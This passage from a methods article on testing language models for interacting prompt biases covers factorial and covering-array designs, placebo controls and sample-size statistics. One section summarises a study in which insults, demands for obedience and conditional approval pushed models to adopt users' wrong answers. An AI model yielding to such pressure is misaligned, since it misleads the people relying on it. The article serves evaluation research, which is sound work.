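They call this a three-way interaction, but it is the sum of the three pairwise interactions and the three-way one. The published figures are enough to separate these terms. The additive predictions give the score for each constraint alone, and averages over groups of nine prompts give the rest. For example, the nine prompts without a persona average 79.5% on GPT-4o-mini. Five of their scores are already known (the bare prompt, the two formats alone and the two urgency levels alone), so the four prompts that combine a format with urgency must average 79.0%. The next table gives the results, averaged over the two "on" levels of each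 factor.

| GPT-4o-mini pass rate | Neither | Format only | Urgency only | Format and urgency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 73.8% | 80.2% | 82.6% | 79.0% |
| Persona | 70.7% | 78.4% | 80.6% | 78.4% |

The interaction between format and urgency is about −10 points in both rows, so the true three-way interaction is about zero. The other two pairwise interactions are slightly positive and bring the total to −7.6. On GPT-4o, the pairwise interactions add up to −5.4 points and the three-way interaction is +1.2. An experiment varying only format and urgency would have found the main result.

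The table also shows that the "degradation" is mostly a smaller gain than the sum of the separate effects, so it is misleading to call it a compound failure. A format or an urgent tone alone raises the pass rate to around 80%, and combining them adds nothing more. Six of the eight triple combinations beat the 73.8% baseline, and the worst scored 73.2%, which is one fewer problem solved. The lowest score among all 27 prompts, 70.1%, came from the generic persona alone.

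JSON is a better candidate for real harm. On GPT-4o-mini, JSON alone scored 79.3%, JSON with one other constraint averaged 75.5%, and JSON with both averaged 74.4%. XML prompts stayed at 81% to 82%. But the drop from JSON alone to the worst triple was not statistically significant (p = 0.076). Jadhav and colleagues report a significant drop, from 82.9% to 73.2% (p = 0.004), but that compares the best single constraint with the worst triple, a pair selected because their scores were far apart.

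The formula also includes the same baseline score twice in every estimate. If chance made that score 3 points too low, all eight estimates would be 6 points too low, so the eight negative results are not independent confirmations. An error of 3 points would not be surprising, since the published odds ratios imply a standard error of about 3 points for the difference between two prompts. However, the persona row doesn't include the bare prompt, and its contrast is also about −10 points, so a baseline that was low by chance probably doesn't explain the negative results. This check is limited because both rows use the same 164 problems.

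The choice of scale doesn't explain the shortfall either. Adding the effects of format and urgency in log-odds predicts a pass rate of 87% without a persona, still well above the actual 79.0%. Perhaps plain prompts lose points for a reason that has little to do with programming ability. The scoring program used a different method to extract code from free-form replies, and the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models had to finish within 512 tokens. If some replies failed for such reasons, either a required format or a request for accuracy might have fixed the problem, leaving nothing for the other to fix. The reasoning model o3-mini shows a similar pattern, scoring 59.8% on the bare prompt and 77% to 92% with any constraint. This explanation is a guess, but the researchers could check it because the program recorded how it extracted each answer.

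Jadhav and colleagues suggest that GPT-4.1 resists compound constraints because OpenAI optimised it to follow instructions, but a comparison of two model families can't establish this. The constraints also had small main effects on the GPT-4.1 models, so there was little effect to combine.

All five models are old by the standards of late 2026, and nobody seems to have published the same three-factor test on newer ones. For format alone, *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested four formats on mathematics, science and logic problems. Asking for a format lowered average accuracy by 0.9 to 6.6 points in six open-weight models and by 5.2 points in GPT-5-nano, but raised it slightly in GPT-5.4-nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast. It is unknown whether personas or urgency interact with format in newer models, and the GPT-4o results are a poor basis for guessing.

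Lee and colleagues' experiment also shows that some factorial designs can't usefully include every combination. They varied whether the prompt requested a format and whether software forced the output into that format. They left out forcing the format without requesting it because that produced incoherent text. As a result, they could measure the effect of adding enforcement to a request, but not whether the two interact.

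### Manipulative prompts

A full factorial experiment can contain interactions that its analysts never calculate. An, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?*, studied four kinds of pressure from users: demands for obedience, insults, approval that depends on the answer, and an order to accept the user's version of reality. They combined these with a system prompt that put either truth or user satisfaction first, and tested the resulting 32 prompts on about 30,000 multiple-choice questions. They measured how often models answered correctly and how often the models gave in to a wrong answer the user had suggested.

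Their statistical model works in log-odds and includes the five main effects and the interaction of the system prompt with each kind of pressure. Two of these interactions are striking. In GPT-5, conditional approval lowers the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.2 when the system prompt puts truth first and by 1.8 when it puts user satisfaction first, so the failure is superadditive even on the stricter log-odds scale. In Gemini 2.5 Pro, the order to accept the user's reality shows a crossover interaction, raising the log-odds of giving in by 1.3 under the truth-first prompt and lowering them by 0.9 under the satisfaction-first prompt. The order's main effect is small and not statistically significant, so someone who analyzed only main effects would have dismissed it.

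However, the formula has no terms for interactions among the four kinds of pressure, which amounts to assuming that insults and conditional approval, for example, don't reinforce each other. When An and colleagues describe some models as nearly additive, they mean only that the system prompt hardly changes the effect of each kind of pressure. Anyone with the results could add the missing terms without running a new experiment, because the 32 conditions contain all six pairs of pressures.

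### Training ingredients and agent components

*Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) used a fractional design to test five published improvements to small language models. The experiment covered 16 of the 32 possible combinations, a half fraction with resolution V. Sengupta trained each combination twice, using different random seeds to change the initial weights and the training data. The outcome was the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text.

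| Change | Average effect on loss |
|---|---|
| Specialised sub-networks ("experts") | −0.098 |
| Muon, a different training algorithm | −0.051 |
| Hybrid attention layers | −0.037 |
| Extra normalisation | −0.019 |
| Attention gate | +0.002 |

The gains from the five changes mostly added up, and the model with all five had the lowest loss of those tested. The largest interaction was between Muon and the hybrid layers. If the three-way interaction aliased with it is negligible, the two changes together reduce loss by about 78% of the sum of their separate reductions, and the hybrid layers reduce loss by 0.049 without Muon but by only 0.024 with it. The benefit of one change can therefore depend substantially on another even when the gains are mostly additive.

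The attention gate shows how testing one change at a time can mislead. It reduced loss by 0.019 when Sengupta added it to the plain model, but had almost no effect on average across the combinations. This may be because it works badly with Muon, but the design cannot distinguish that interaction from a three-way interaction of the other three changes. The second seed could not separate them either, because repeating the same combinations reproduces the same aliases, but it did show that random variation was only about a sixth of what the first seed had suggested.

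Additive effects can also explain why more components sometimes make a system worse. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 subsets of five components of AI agents, including tools, memory and planning. On a question-answering task, a small Llama model scored 0.233 with tools alone and 0.177 with all five components. Planning and memory were harmful on average, so including them could lower the score without any interaction. A formula that only added up the components' effects explained 87% of the variance in left-out configurations, against 75% for one that included pairwise interactions. But the interaction formula had 16 parameters and only 32 averages to fit, so it was likely to overfit, and its poor predictions don't prove that interactions are absent.

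### Length, order, wording and placebo text

Adding a cue to a prompt also makes the prompt longer, moves other text and introduces particular wording. Each of these changes can be mistaken for a bias or an interaction. Jadhav and colleagues acknowledge that prompt length increased with the number of constraints and argue that this is inherent to compound prompts. Length and content do increase together in the prompts people write, but an experiment can still separate them.

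When a cue is absent, testers can put neutral placebo text in its place. In a test of the radiology cues, the first slot might contain either "a senior radiologist is confident that this is a tumour" or "a senior radiologist requested this scan", and the second either a misleading detail or an irrelevant one. All four prompts then have about the same length and structure. A version with empty slots is also worth keeping, to measure the filler's own effect.

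*Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (Ovcharov, 2026) shows how much such a control can matter. Adding worked examples to a prompt made it five to eight times longer and changed the models' internal activity. Random text of the same length produced 79% as much change as the real examples in Llama 3.3 70B, but only 14% as much in Granite 8B. Ovcharov notes that random text is an imperfect placebo because it also differs from real examples in vocabulary and grammar. Ordinary sentences are better, but even these can influence answers, as the experiments with animal lists showed. Testers should therefore average results over several placebos.

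Without a placebo, the cause of an effect can be unclear. In *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap* (2026), adding any of the tested personas reversed a model's choice in one setting. The researchers had not tried a meaningless prefix of the same length, so they could not tell whether the persona or just the extra text caused the reversal. Placebos need testing too. A pilot placebo for *Form, Not Content?* (2026) accidentally damaged the task description. The corrected version kept the task and layout fixed and replaced only one block of facts.

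When the bias being tested is a suggested wrong answer, the control prompt can mention the same answer without endorsing it. In one condition, *AfriSyCo* (2026) names a false answer but tells the model not to rely on it. Comparing this condition with a prompt that asserts the answer separates the effect of endorsing the answer from the effect of merely mentioning it.

**Order.** The simplest rule is to keep the cues in a fixed order, as in *TCARD* (2026), where every prompt contains exactly 3 of 15 possible instructions. (Including the same number of instructions in every prompt also limits differences in length, but without baseline or single-cue prompts, testers can't calculate the effect of each instruction on its own.) Results from one order may not apply to another. In *Silent Arbitration* (2026), the order of two personas had only a small effect, but in Bhattacharjee and colleagues'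 tests, a user profile lost influence when a long conversation separated it from the question. When a prompt contains two cues, testers should try both orders and report the results separately before averaging them.

A factor such as "authority" can be worded in many ways, and an effect found with one wording may not appear with others. In *BiAxisBias*, switching among five equivalent questions changed the model's answer in 17.1% of cases. Some of this was random variation between calls. Across three observations, answers varied in 10.5% of cases when the wording changed and in 6.3% when the prompt stayed the same. Testers therefore need to repeat identical prompts as well as paraphrase them to measure the effect of wording.

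Paraphrases can also serve as a baseline for judging the size of an effect. *Silent Arbitration* compares three ways of framing a pair of conflicting instructions. On a scale from 0 (identical distributions of responses) to 1 (no overlap), responses to different framings differed by 0.283 on average, while responses to paraphrases of a single framing differed by 0.032.

The best approach is to repeat the whole factorial in several wordings chosen in advance. *AfriSyCo* did this with a two-factor experiment on 1,415 cases, using three families of prompts. It calculated each contrast within a wording, averaged the contrasts over the wordings for each case, and then averaged over the cases. An interaction with the same sign in every wording is more likely to reflect the biases themselves, but three wordings give little evidence of how much the result would vary across the others that users might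 choose.

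## Covering many possible combinations with few tests

A full factorial suits about five on/off factors, but a list of suspected weaknesses can easily be longer, and ten factors make 1,024 combinations. Software testers handle the same problem with *combinatorial testing*. They run a short list of tests chosen so that every combination of a few settings appears in at least one test.

A list of tests has *t-way coverage* if, for any t factors, every combination of their levels appears in at least one test. Such a list is called a *covering array* of strength t. Strength 2, or pairwise coverage, requires any two on/off factors to appear with both on, both off, and each on without the other. Ten on/off factors form 45 pairs with four combinations each, or 180 combinations in total. A single test covers 45 of them, one for each pair, so the list can be very short.

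### Building a covering array by hand

Six tests are enough for ten factors. Serra, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints*, describe a construction by Kleitman and Spencer that needs only pencil and paper. In the first test, every factor is on. In the other five, each factor is on exactly twice, and no two factors are on in the same two tests. There are ten ways to choose two tests out of five, one for each factor.

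| Test | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Any two factors in the array appear in all four on/off combinations. Both are on in test 1. Each factor is also on in two of the last five tests, and no two factors have the same two, so each is on in some test where the other is off. The two factors cover at most four of the last five tests between them, so both are off in at least one.

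In general, $N$ tests can cover every pair among at most

$$\binom{N-1}{\lceil N/2\rceil}$$

on/off factors, where $\lceil N/2\rceil$ is half of $N$, rounded up. That is 4 factors for five tests, 10 for six, 15 for seven and 35 for eight. The 190 pairs among twenty cues therefore need only eight tests.

Arrays of higher strength need more tests. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, give a three-way array that covers ten on/off factors in 13 tests. They explain that the number of tests grows in proportion to $v^t \log n$ for $n$ factors with $v$ levels each, where $t$ is the strength. Adding factors therefore requires few extra tests, while adding levels or raising the strength requires many.

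A prompt with ten misleading cues at once may look absurd. Testers can avoid it by swapping "on" and "off" throughout some columns, since Serra and colleagues prove that doing this to any column preserves coverage. Making the swap in columns A, D, E, H and J leaves every test with exactly five cues on. *TCARD* also keeps the number of cues constant.

Some combinations are impossible. For example, a prompt cannot both leave out the doctor's opinion and state it emphatically. Testers can't just delete the tests that contain impossible combinations, because those tests may be the only ones that cover certain valid combinations. *A Survey of Constrained Combinatorial Testing* (Wu, Nie and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a word processor that cannot make text both superscript and subscript. Three of the nine tests in a pairwise array include both, and one of those three is also the only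 test of bold text with red underlining. Testers have to build the array around the forbidden pairs from the start, usually with software, because finding the shortest such array is computationally hard.

### Evidence from software failures

Records of software failures provide the case for covering only small combinations. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) analysed 329 error reports from a NASA system for managing scientific data and compared them with earlier studies. It counted how many conditions had to hold to cause each failure. If a microwave oven fails only on high power with the timer at 20 minutes, the number is two. The next table, from the 2010 guide by Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, shows the share of failures that needed no more than the given number of conditions. It also includes a later study of network security software.

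| Conditions | Medical devices | Web browser | Web server | NASA database | Network security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 29% | 42% | 68% | 17% |
| 2 | 97% | 76% | 70% | 93% | 62% |
| 3 | 99% | 95% | 89% | 98% | 87% |
| 4 | 100% | 97% | 96% | 100% | 98% |
| 5 | – | 99% | 96% | – | 100% |
| 6 | – | 100% | 100% | – | – |

Testing one condition at a time would have missed 83% of the network security failures, and testing all pairs would have missed 38%. No failure needed more than six conditions to trigger it. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* therefore recommends testing all combinations of four to six conditions for strong assurance, but warns that this may still miss some defects.

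However, only 109 of 342 medical device recalls contained enough detail to count the conditions. A failure that needs seven conditions is also rarer in use and harder to reproduce, so people are less likely to report and explain it. For the browser and server, the counts may instead be too high, because the researchers counted a condition as necessary when a report was unclear.

The pattern may exist because programs rarely check many variables at once. Of 7,685 branching conditions in aircraft software, 74% involved one variable and another 20% involved two. But most of the recorded failures needed more conditions than this distribution suggests, so it can explain the pattern only in part.

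### Why the pattern may not hold for language models

A language model has no such branches for a prompt to trigger. Its errors become gradually more likely as cues accumulate, so there may be no definite number of conditions needed to cause one. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo also limited their argument to software whose inputs take a few discrete values and whose behaviour does not depend on complex sequences of events. Language models accept almost unlimited wordings, and their answers can depend on a whole conversation.

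In Boix-Adsera and Tessler's animal lists, larger combinations mattered little, which gives some support for covering only small ones. But an error may need many cues even when interactions are weak. In the invented example with ten cues that each add 0.5 to the log-odds of an error, any two raise the error rate only from 1% to 2.7%, while all ten raise it to 60%.

Whether a pairwise array reveals this failure is partly luck. With the array in the table, the error rate is 60% in test 1 and 6.9% in each of the others. With the swapped version, it is 11% in all six tests. Both arrays cover every pair of settings, but the second omits the worst case. It therefore makes sense to add a few tests that combine all the cues favouring the same wrong answer.

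Other cues can also hide a failure. Test 1 is the only test in which A and H are both on, and eight other cues are on too. If some of those favour the right answer, the model may pass even though A and H alone would mislead it. Testing each pair several times, with different other cues, makes it less likely that a failure stays hidden.

### The cost of random outputs

A conventional program usually gives the same result every time, so one run of a test is enough. Suppose instead that a combination of cues causes an error 8% of the time. One run will miss it 92% of the time. For a 95% chance of at least one error, the number of runs $n$ must satisfy

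$$1-(1-0.08)^n \ge 0.95,$$

which takes 36 runs. Running six tests 36 times each requires 216 answers, still far fewer than one answer for each of the 1,024 combinations. An error that occurs 2% of the time would need 149 runs per test.

These runs should use different questions where possible. An 8% error rate can mean that every question fails 8% of the time, or that 8% of the questions always fail and the rest never do. In the second case, 36 runs of a single question will probably produce no failures, while 36 different questions still have a 95% chance of including one that fails.

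Seeing one error doesn't show that the combination caused it. If the model makes the same error 3% of the time without any cues, 36 runs have a 67% chance of producing it at least once. The tester has to compare error rates, which takes more answers than spotting a single failure.

### From a failed test to the responsible pair

A covering array can reveal that something fails but often cannot show which combination is responsible. Suppose that only test 1 in the table fails and that a single pair of settings is to blame. Of the 45 pairs in that test, 30 also appear in tests that passed, which rules them out. The other 15 remain suspects. The array cannot measure interactions either, because six error rates are too few to estimate ten main effects and 45 pairwise interactions. (A fractional factorial with enough tests can separate them, if larger interactions are negligible.)

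A *locating array* solves the first problem by giving every pair of settings its own pattern of passes and failures. *Finding minimum locating arrays using a CSP solver* (Konishi, Nakagawa and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a printer that has four settings: layout, paper size, colour and two-sided printing. Five tests cover all pairs, but if only the third test fails, any of three pairs could be the cause. With the paper's seven-test locating array, if only the fourth and fifth tests fail, the cause must be black-and-white printing combined with two-sided printing, because no other pair appears in exactly those two tests.

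For ten on/off factors, the smallest locating array that Konishi and colleagues found has 11 tests, compared with six for a covering array. It works only if at most one pair is at fault and every test containing that pair fails. Neither is safe to assume for a language model, because with an 8% failure rate some tests containing the pair would pass, and several pairs may do harm at once.

*Faster Location in Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Dougherty, Green and Kim, 2023) deals with noise by requiring each combination to appear in several tests, and the pattern of tests in which it appears to differ in several places from that of any other combination, so that one wrong result has less effect. Locating two faulty pairs at once is much harder. With 20 factors at three levels each, there are 1,710 possible pairs of settings and about 1.5 million ways to choose two of them. Checking that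 all these choices have different patterns takes over a trillion comparisons. When testing a language model, it is usually more practical to use a covering array to find suspicious combinations and then run a small factorial experiment on the few cues involved.

### Joint failures in questions about images

A large experiment shows that reduced test lists can miss errors that only certain combinations cause. In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) gave four models 1,500 questions about images and altered the image, the question, or both. They used five types of image alteration, such as blur and JPEG compression, and five types of text alteration, such as typos and wrong capital letters. Each type had four strengths, making 20 altered versions of each image and 20 of each question. They tested all 400 combinations for every question and collected 2.6 million answers in total. In one case, a model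 still correctly answered "black" when given only a slight blur or only a few misread characters, but answered "brown" when given both.

Qwen2.5-VL answered 71.5% of the unaltered questions correctly, 69.4% with one alteration, and 67.3% with both the image and the question altered. In all four models, the second alteration lowered accuracy by the same amount as the first, to within 0.1 percentage points. So the interaction contrast, averaged over all alterations, was close to zero.

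The results are different for individual questions. The next table includes only questions that a model answered correctly without alterations and in all 40 tests of a single alteration. The last two columns cover the questions that also passed a reduced list of joint tests, and show what share of them still failed at least one other test.

| Model | Questions that passed all single tests | Failed in some combination | Still failed after passing the 25 strongest combinations | Still failed after passing 100 equal-strength combinations |
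|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 145 | 61.4% | 42.3% | 30.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 550 | 21.3% | 8.8% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 540 | 28.7% | 14.1% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3-VL | 658 | 25.8% | 11.4% | 7.0% |

The average contrast can be near zero even when these failures occur, because other questions offset them. For instance, when either alteration alone would make an answer wrong, adding the separate losses counts that question twice.

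The failures were also too clustered and repeatable to be just random slips over 400 attempts. In the two Qwen models, fewer than 0.6% of the joint tests on these questions failed. At these rates, random failures would have affected more than 80% of the questions at least once, but the actual failures were concentrated in about a quarter of them, most of which failed in two or more combinations. When the researchers reran the tests, about 90% of the failures happened again, while fewer than 1% of comparable passing tests turned into failures. Some of the failures were grading disputes, however. The researchers reviewed 71 cases in which a question had failed only once and upheld the failure in 57.

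Testing only the strongest combinations misses some failures because a stronger alteration doesn't just add to the weaker one. The researchers generated each strength separately, so the typos at strength 4 could fall on different letters from those at strength 3.

Wan and Wang also compared ways of choosing 25 joint tests per question. The next table shows what share of the vulnerable questions each method found.

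| Method | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 43% | 44% |
| Pairwise covering array | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest alterations first | 65% | 68% |
| Order learned from other models' failures | 80% | 80% |

Covering arrays did better than random choice but worse than starting with the strongest alterations. The researchers treated image alteration type, image alteration strength, text alteration type and text alteration strength as four separate factors. In a pairwise array of 25 tests, each type of image alteration then meets each type of text alteration only once. Blur and typos, for example, appear together at only one of their 16 combinations of strengths, which may not be one that causes a failure. What pairwise coverage guarantees therefore depends on how the tester defines the factors. If the researchers had instead treated the 20 altered images and 20 altered questions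 as the levels of two factors, pairwise coverage would have required all 400 combinations.

The learned order did best, but it depends on results from other models, and collecting those from scratch requires over 300,000 answers. This order is more useful to a developer who already has such results from earlier versions of a model. All four models tested are small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and the alterations make the input harder to read rather than pushing the model towards a particular answer. The percentages may be quite different for misleading cues in larger models.

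### Predicting larger combinations from pairs

Testers can also predict the results of larger combinations instead of running them. Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) tried this in *TESTIFAI* on four image tasks, including reading traffic signs, and one text task, judging whether two questions mean the same thing. For each task, they altered the inputs in three ways, each at one of five strengths or not at all, which makes 216 combinations. Their tool, TestifAI, ran the 91 combinations with at most two alterations. It then trained a random forest, a statistical model that averages many decision trees, on the results and used it to predict accuracy for the 125 combinations with all three.

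More than 90% of the forest's predictions across all 216 combinations were off by no more than 10 percentage points, though this includes the 91 combinations it was trained on. Averaged over groups of combinations, the error was mostly below 7 points. The forest was not trained on any combinations in which all three alterations had strength 3 or more, so this group was a harder test. The error in the group's average reached 10.9 points on one task. The method reduced the number of model answers needed by roughly 60% to 80%.

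Random forests predict by averaging outcomes from their training data, so they can never predict an accuracy lower than the lowest in that data. If three alterations together do more harm than any tested pair, TestifAI will underestimate the damage. An additive formula in log-odds can at least predict results worse than any it was fitted to. Arif and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail when larger combinations have effects that don't appear in pairs, and recommend running a few three-way tests if this seems likely.

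They also describe a simpler forecast for alterations that act independently, which multiplies together the model's accuracy under each one. Unlike the earlier formula for independent causes, it does not correct for the model's ordinary errors. The model that detects objects in driving scenes was correct 82.2% of the time without alterations, so for three alterations that have no effect, the forecast would be an accuracy of 55.5%.

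### Combinations missing from the data

A model may also fail on a combination because its training data contained no examples of it. *Set-difference coverage* measures how many combinations in one dataset are missing from another. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, use the formula

$$\text{SDCC}^t(T,S)=\frac{|T^t\setminus S^t|}{|T^t|},$$

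where $T^t$ and $S^t$ are the sets of t-way combinations that appear in the test and training data. The result is 0 if the training data contain every combination in the test data, and 1 if they contain none.

Cody and colleagues trained a neural network on upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether it has a closed loop, how dark the image is, and its position in a compressed representation of the images. They split the rotated images into those whose pairs of factor levels all appeared in the training data and those with at least one new pair.

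| Rotation | Accuracy, all pairs in training data | Accuracy, at least one new pair |
|---|---|---|
| 15° | 96% | 81% |
| 30° | 76% | 51% |
| 45° | 49% | 18% |
| 60° | 31% | 10% |

Images with new pairs are clearly harder, but this doesn't prove that the missing combinations cause the errors. These images may just look less like any upright digit. The result also depends on the choice of factors. In early experiments without the compressed representation, coverage did not correlate with errors, because rotation hardly affects the other three factors. When the researchers trained the network further on only the images with new pairs, its accuracy on rotated digits did not improve.

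Developers who use someone else's language model usually can't inspect its training data, but they can apply the same formula to data they do have. For the hospital assistant, $T$ could be a sample of real requests and $S$ the team's test set. If the requests contain 150 different pairs of settings and 30 of them never appear in the tests, the formula gives 20%, and those 30 pairs are the next ones to test. A low percentage is only weak evidence that the tests are adequate, because the formula counts a pair as covered after one example, while it takes 36 examples to reliably detect an error that occurs 8% of the time.

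## Choosing sample sizes and analysing the results

A few dozen answers are enough to catch an error that occurs 8% of the time, but showing that two biases interact can take thousands. Suppose a model makes errors 1% of the time with no bias present, 3% with either of two biases and 8% with both. Each bias alone adds 2 points, so if their effects simply added together, the error rate with both would be 5%. The interaction is the remaining 3 points.

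### The cost of detecting an interaction

The interaction contrast combines four measured error rates, and each has its own random error. With $n$ independent trials in each condition, the variance of the contrast is

$$\frac{p_{00}(1-p_{00})+p_{10}(1-p_{10})+p_{01}(1-p_{01})+p_{11}(1-p_{11})}{n}.$$

All four terms have a plus sign because random error in any condition's rate adds to the uncertainty of the contrast, whether the formula adds or subtracts that rate. In the example, the numerator is 0.1417. The square root of the variance is the *standard error*, the typical size of the random error.

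The *power* of an experiment is its chance of producing a statistically significant result if the effect is real. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the true effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors away from zero. This gives

$$n = \frac{2.8^2 \times 0.1417}{0.03^2} \approx 1{,}230$$

trials per condition, or 4,920 in total. Detecting one bias alone, which raises the error rate from 1% to 3%, takes about 760 trials in each of two conditions, or 1,520 in total.

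The cost rises steeply as the interaction shrinks. The next table keeps the first three error rates and changes only the fourth.

| Error rate with both biases | Interaction | Trials per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 6 points | 360 |
| 8% | 3 points | 1,230 |
| 6.5% | 1.5 points | 4,490 |
| 6% | 1 point | 9,760 |

Halving the size of an interaction roughly quadruples the number of trials needed to detect it. In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), the statistician Andrew Gelman considers an interaction half as large as the main effect. In a balanced experiment, the interaction's standard error is twice the main effect's, so its ratio of effect to standard error is a quarter as large. Matching the main effect's power therefore takes 4² = 16 times as many trials. An experiment with 80% power for the main effect has only 10% power for such an interaction.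 If the estimated interaction is statistically significant, it will on average be more than three times its true size.

The factor of 16 depends on the assumption that the interaction is half as large. If two biases raise the error rate only when combined, the interaction is twice each main effect, and both take the same number of trials to detect. With error rates of 1%, 1%, 1% and 8%, the formula gives only 165 trials per condition, so failures that occur only when biases combine take the fewest trials to confirm. However, 165 trials at a 1% error rate produce only one or two errors, and the formula is unreliable with so few. It is safer to simulate the experiment many times at the assumed error rates and count how often the planned analysis finds the interaction. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, offers both a formula and a simulation for two-model comparisons.

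Accepting more false positives is a poor substitute for more data. *Power for tests of interaction* calculated the power of medical studies to detect interactions. In one case, a study of 225 people had 21% power at the 5% significance level and 45% at the 20% level. A study four times as large had 63% power at the 5% level.

Data Colada, a blog on research methods, suggests why many small studies report interactions anyway. Some researchers try different analyses until one is significant. Others see that one effect is significant and another isn't, and conclude that the two differ. Suppose a bias raises the error rate from 1% to 3% when a second bias is absent, and from 3% to 5% when it is present. If a study with 500 trials per condition finds exactly these rates, the first increase is significant and the second is not, although both are 2 percentage points. Showing an interaction requires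 a test of the difference between the two increases.

Testers who can't guess the error rates in advance can keep sampling until the estimate is precise enough. *optstop*, an open-source tool from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), works this way. However, stopping as soon as the result becomes significant makes false positives more likely, because every extra look at the data is another chance to get one.

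### Logistic regression

*Logistic regression* estimates effects in log-odds. For two biases, the equation without an interaction term is

$$\text{log-odds of an error} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2,$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1 if the bias is present and 0 if not. This equation assumes that each bias has the same effect in log-odds whether or not the other is present. Adding a term $\beta_3 x_1 x_2$ drops that assumption and lets the equation match all four error rates exactly. In the example, $\beta_0$ is −4.60, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are both 1.12, and $\beta_3$ is −0.09.

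The interaction coefficient is about −0.09, which is close to zero and slightly negative, although the joint effect exceeds the sum of the separate effects by 3 percentage points. With 1,230 trials per condition, the coefficient's 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.84 to 0.67. A tester who looked only at the coefficient would report no interaction, even though a test in percentage points had an 80% chance of detecting one with the same data. Detecting a coefficient this small would take about 200,000 trials per condition.

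A little algebra shows why a zero coefficient can accompany a superadditive error rate. If $\beta_3$ is zero, the two biases multiply the odds by $e^{\beta_1}$ and $e^{\beta_2}$ separately and by $e^{\beta_1+\beta_2}$ together. Relative to the baseline odds, the interaction contrast is then

$$e^{\beta_1+\beta_2}-e^{\beta_1}-e^{\beta_2}+1=(e^{\beta_1}-1)(e^{\beta_2}-1),$$

which is positive whenever both biases do harm. When errors are rare, odds are close to probabilities, so this is approximately the RERI. *A Tutorial on Interaction* gives the version that includes $\beta_3$, with $e^{\beta_1+\beta_2+\beta_3}$ as the first term. In the example it yields 3.5, compared with a true RERI of 3.

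Researchers often skip this conversion. In a review of 75 epidemiological studies cited in the tutorial, 61% examined interactions or subgroup differences, but only one study reported an additive measure. Testers can avoid the problem by using the fitted equation to predict all four error rates and calculating the contrast from those. With just two on/off biases, they can subtract the measured rates directly. Regression is more useful when an experiment has many factors or compares several models.

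$\beta_1$ is a single effect if the analyst codes the factors as 0 and 1, but a main effect if the analyst codes them as −½ and +½. Software may label it a "main effect" in either case.

A team that has saved only its failed transcripts could still learn something about how two biases interact. If testers set the biases independently and at random, the odds ratio between them among the failed answers equals the joint risk ratio divided by the product of the two separate risk ratios. With 1,000 trials per condition, the example produces 10 failures with neither bias, 30 with each bias alone and 80 with both. The odds ratio is (80 × 10)/(30 × 30), or 0.89, so the risk ratios almost multiply. The method is risky for incidents from real use, because the cues may not occur independently there.

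### Repeated questions and several wordings

The formula for $n$ assumes independent trials, which usually means a different question every time. Testers can do better by asking each question in all four conditions. For question $i$ the contrast is

$$d_i = y_{11}-y_{10}-y_{01}+y_{00},$$

where $y$ is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. The estimated interaction is the average of these values, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of questions. A difficult question tends to fail in several conditions, and the subtraction removes much of this shared difficulty. If errors in any two conditions have a correlation of 0.3, the example needs about 870 questions instead of 1,230. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the same approach, with question-level differences, for comparing two models.

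Repeating a question is less useful than adding a new one. Suppose a tester collects ten answers to each of 100 questions, and answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.5. The 1,000 answers then estimate an error rate only as precisely as 182 independent answers would, so treating them all as independent makes the standard error too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study from the same year which found that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. With standard errors that small, a reported 95% confidence interval contains the true value only about 57% to 76% of the time.

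The standard remedy is to resample whole questions. The analyst draws questions at random, with repeats allowed, and keeps all the answers and paraphrases for each one. The analyst then recalculates the contrast for thousands of such samples to see how much it would vary with a different set of questions.

This method does not account for variation in how the biases are worded if every question uses the same few phrases. Suppose the interaction has a standard deviation of 2 points across wordings of the expert's opinion. The average over three wordings then has a standard error of about 1.2 points from wording alone, and adding questions will not reduce it. A test of a general claim about expert opinions would have 80% power only for interactions of at least 3.2 points. With twelve wordings, this minimum falls to 1.6 points. A tester with a fixed budget should therefore often add more wordings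 before collecting more answers.

### Results that can mislead

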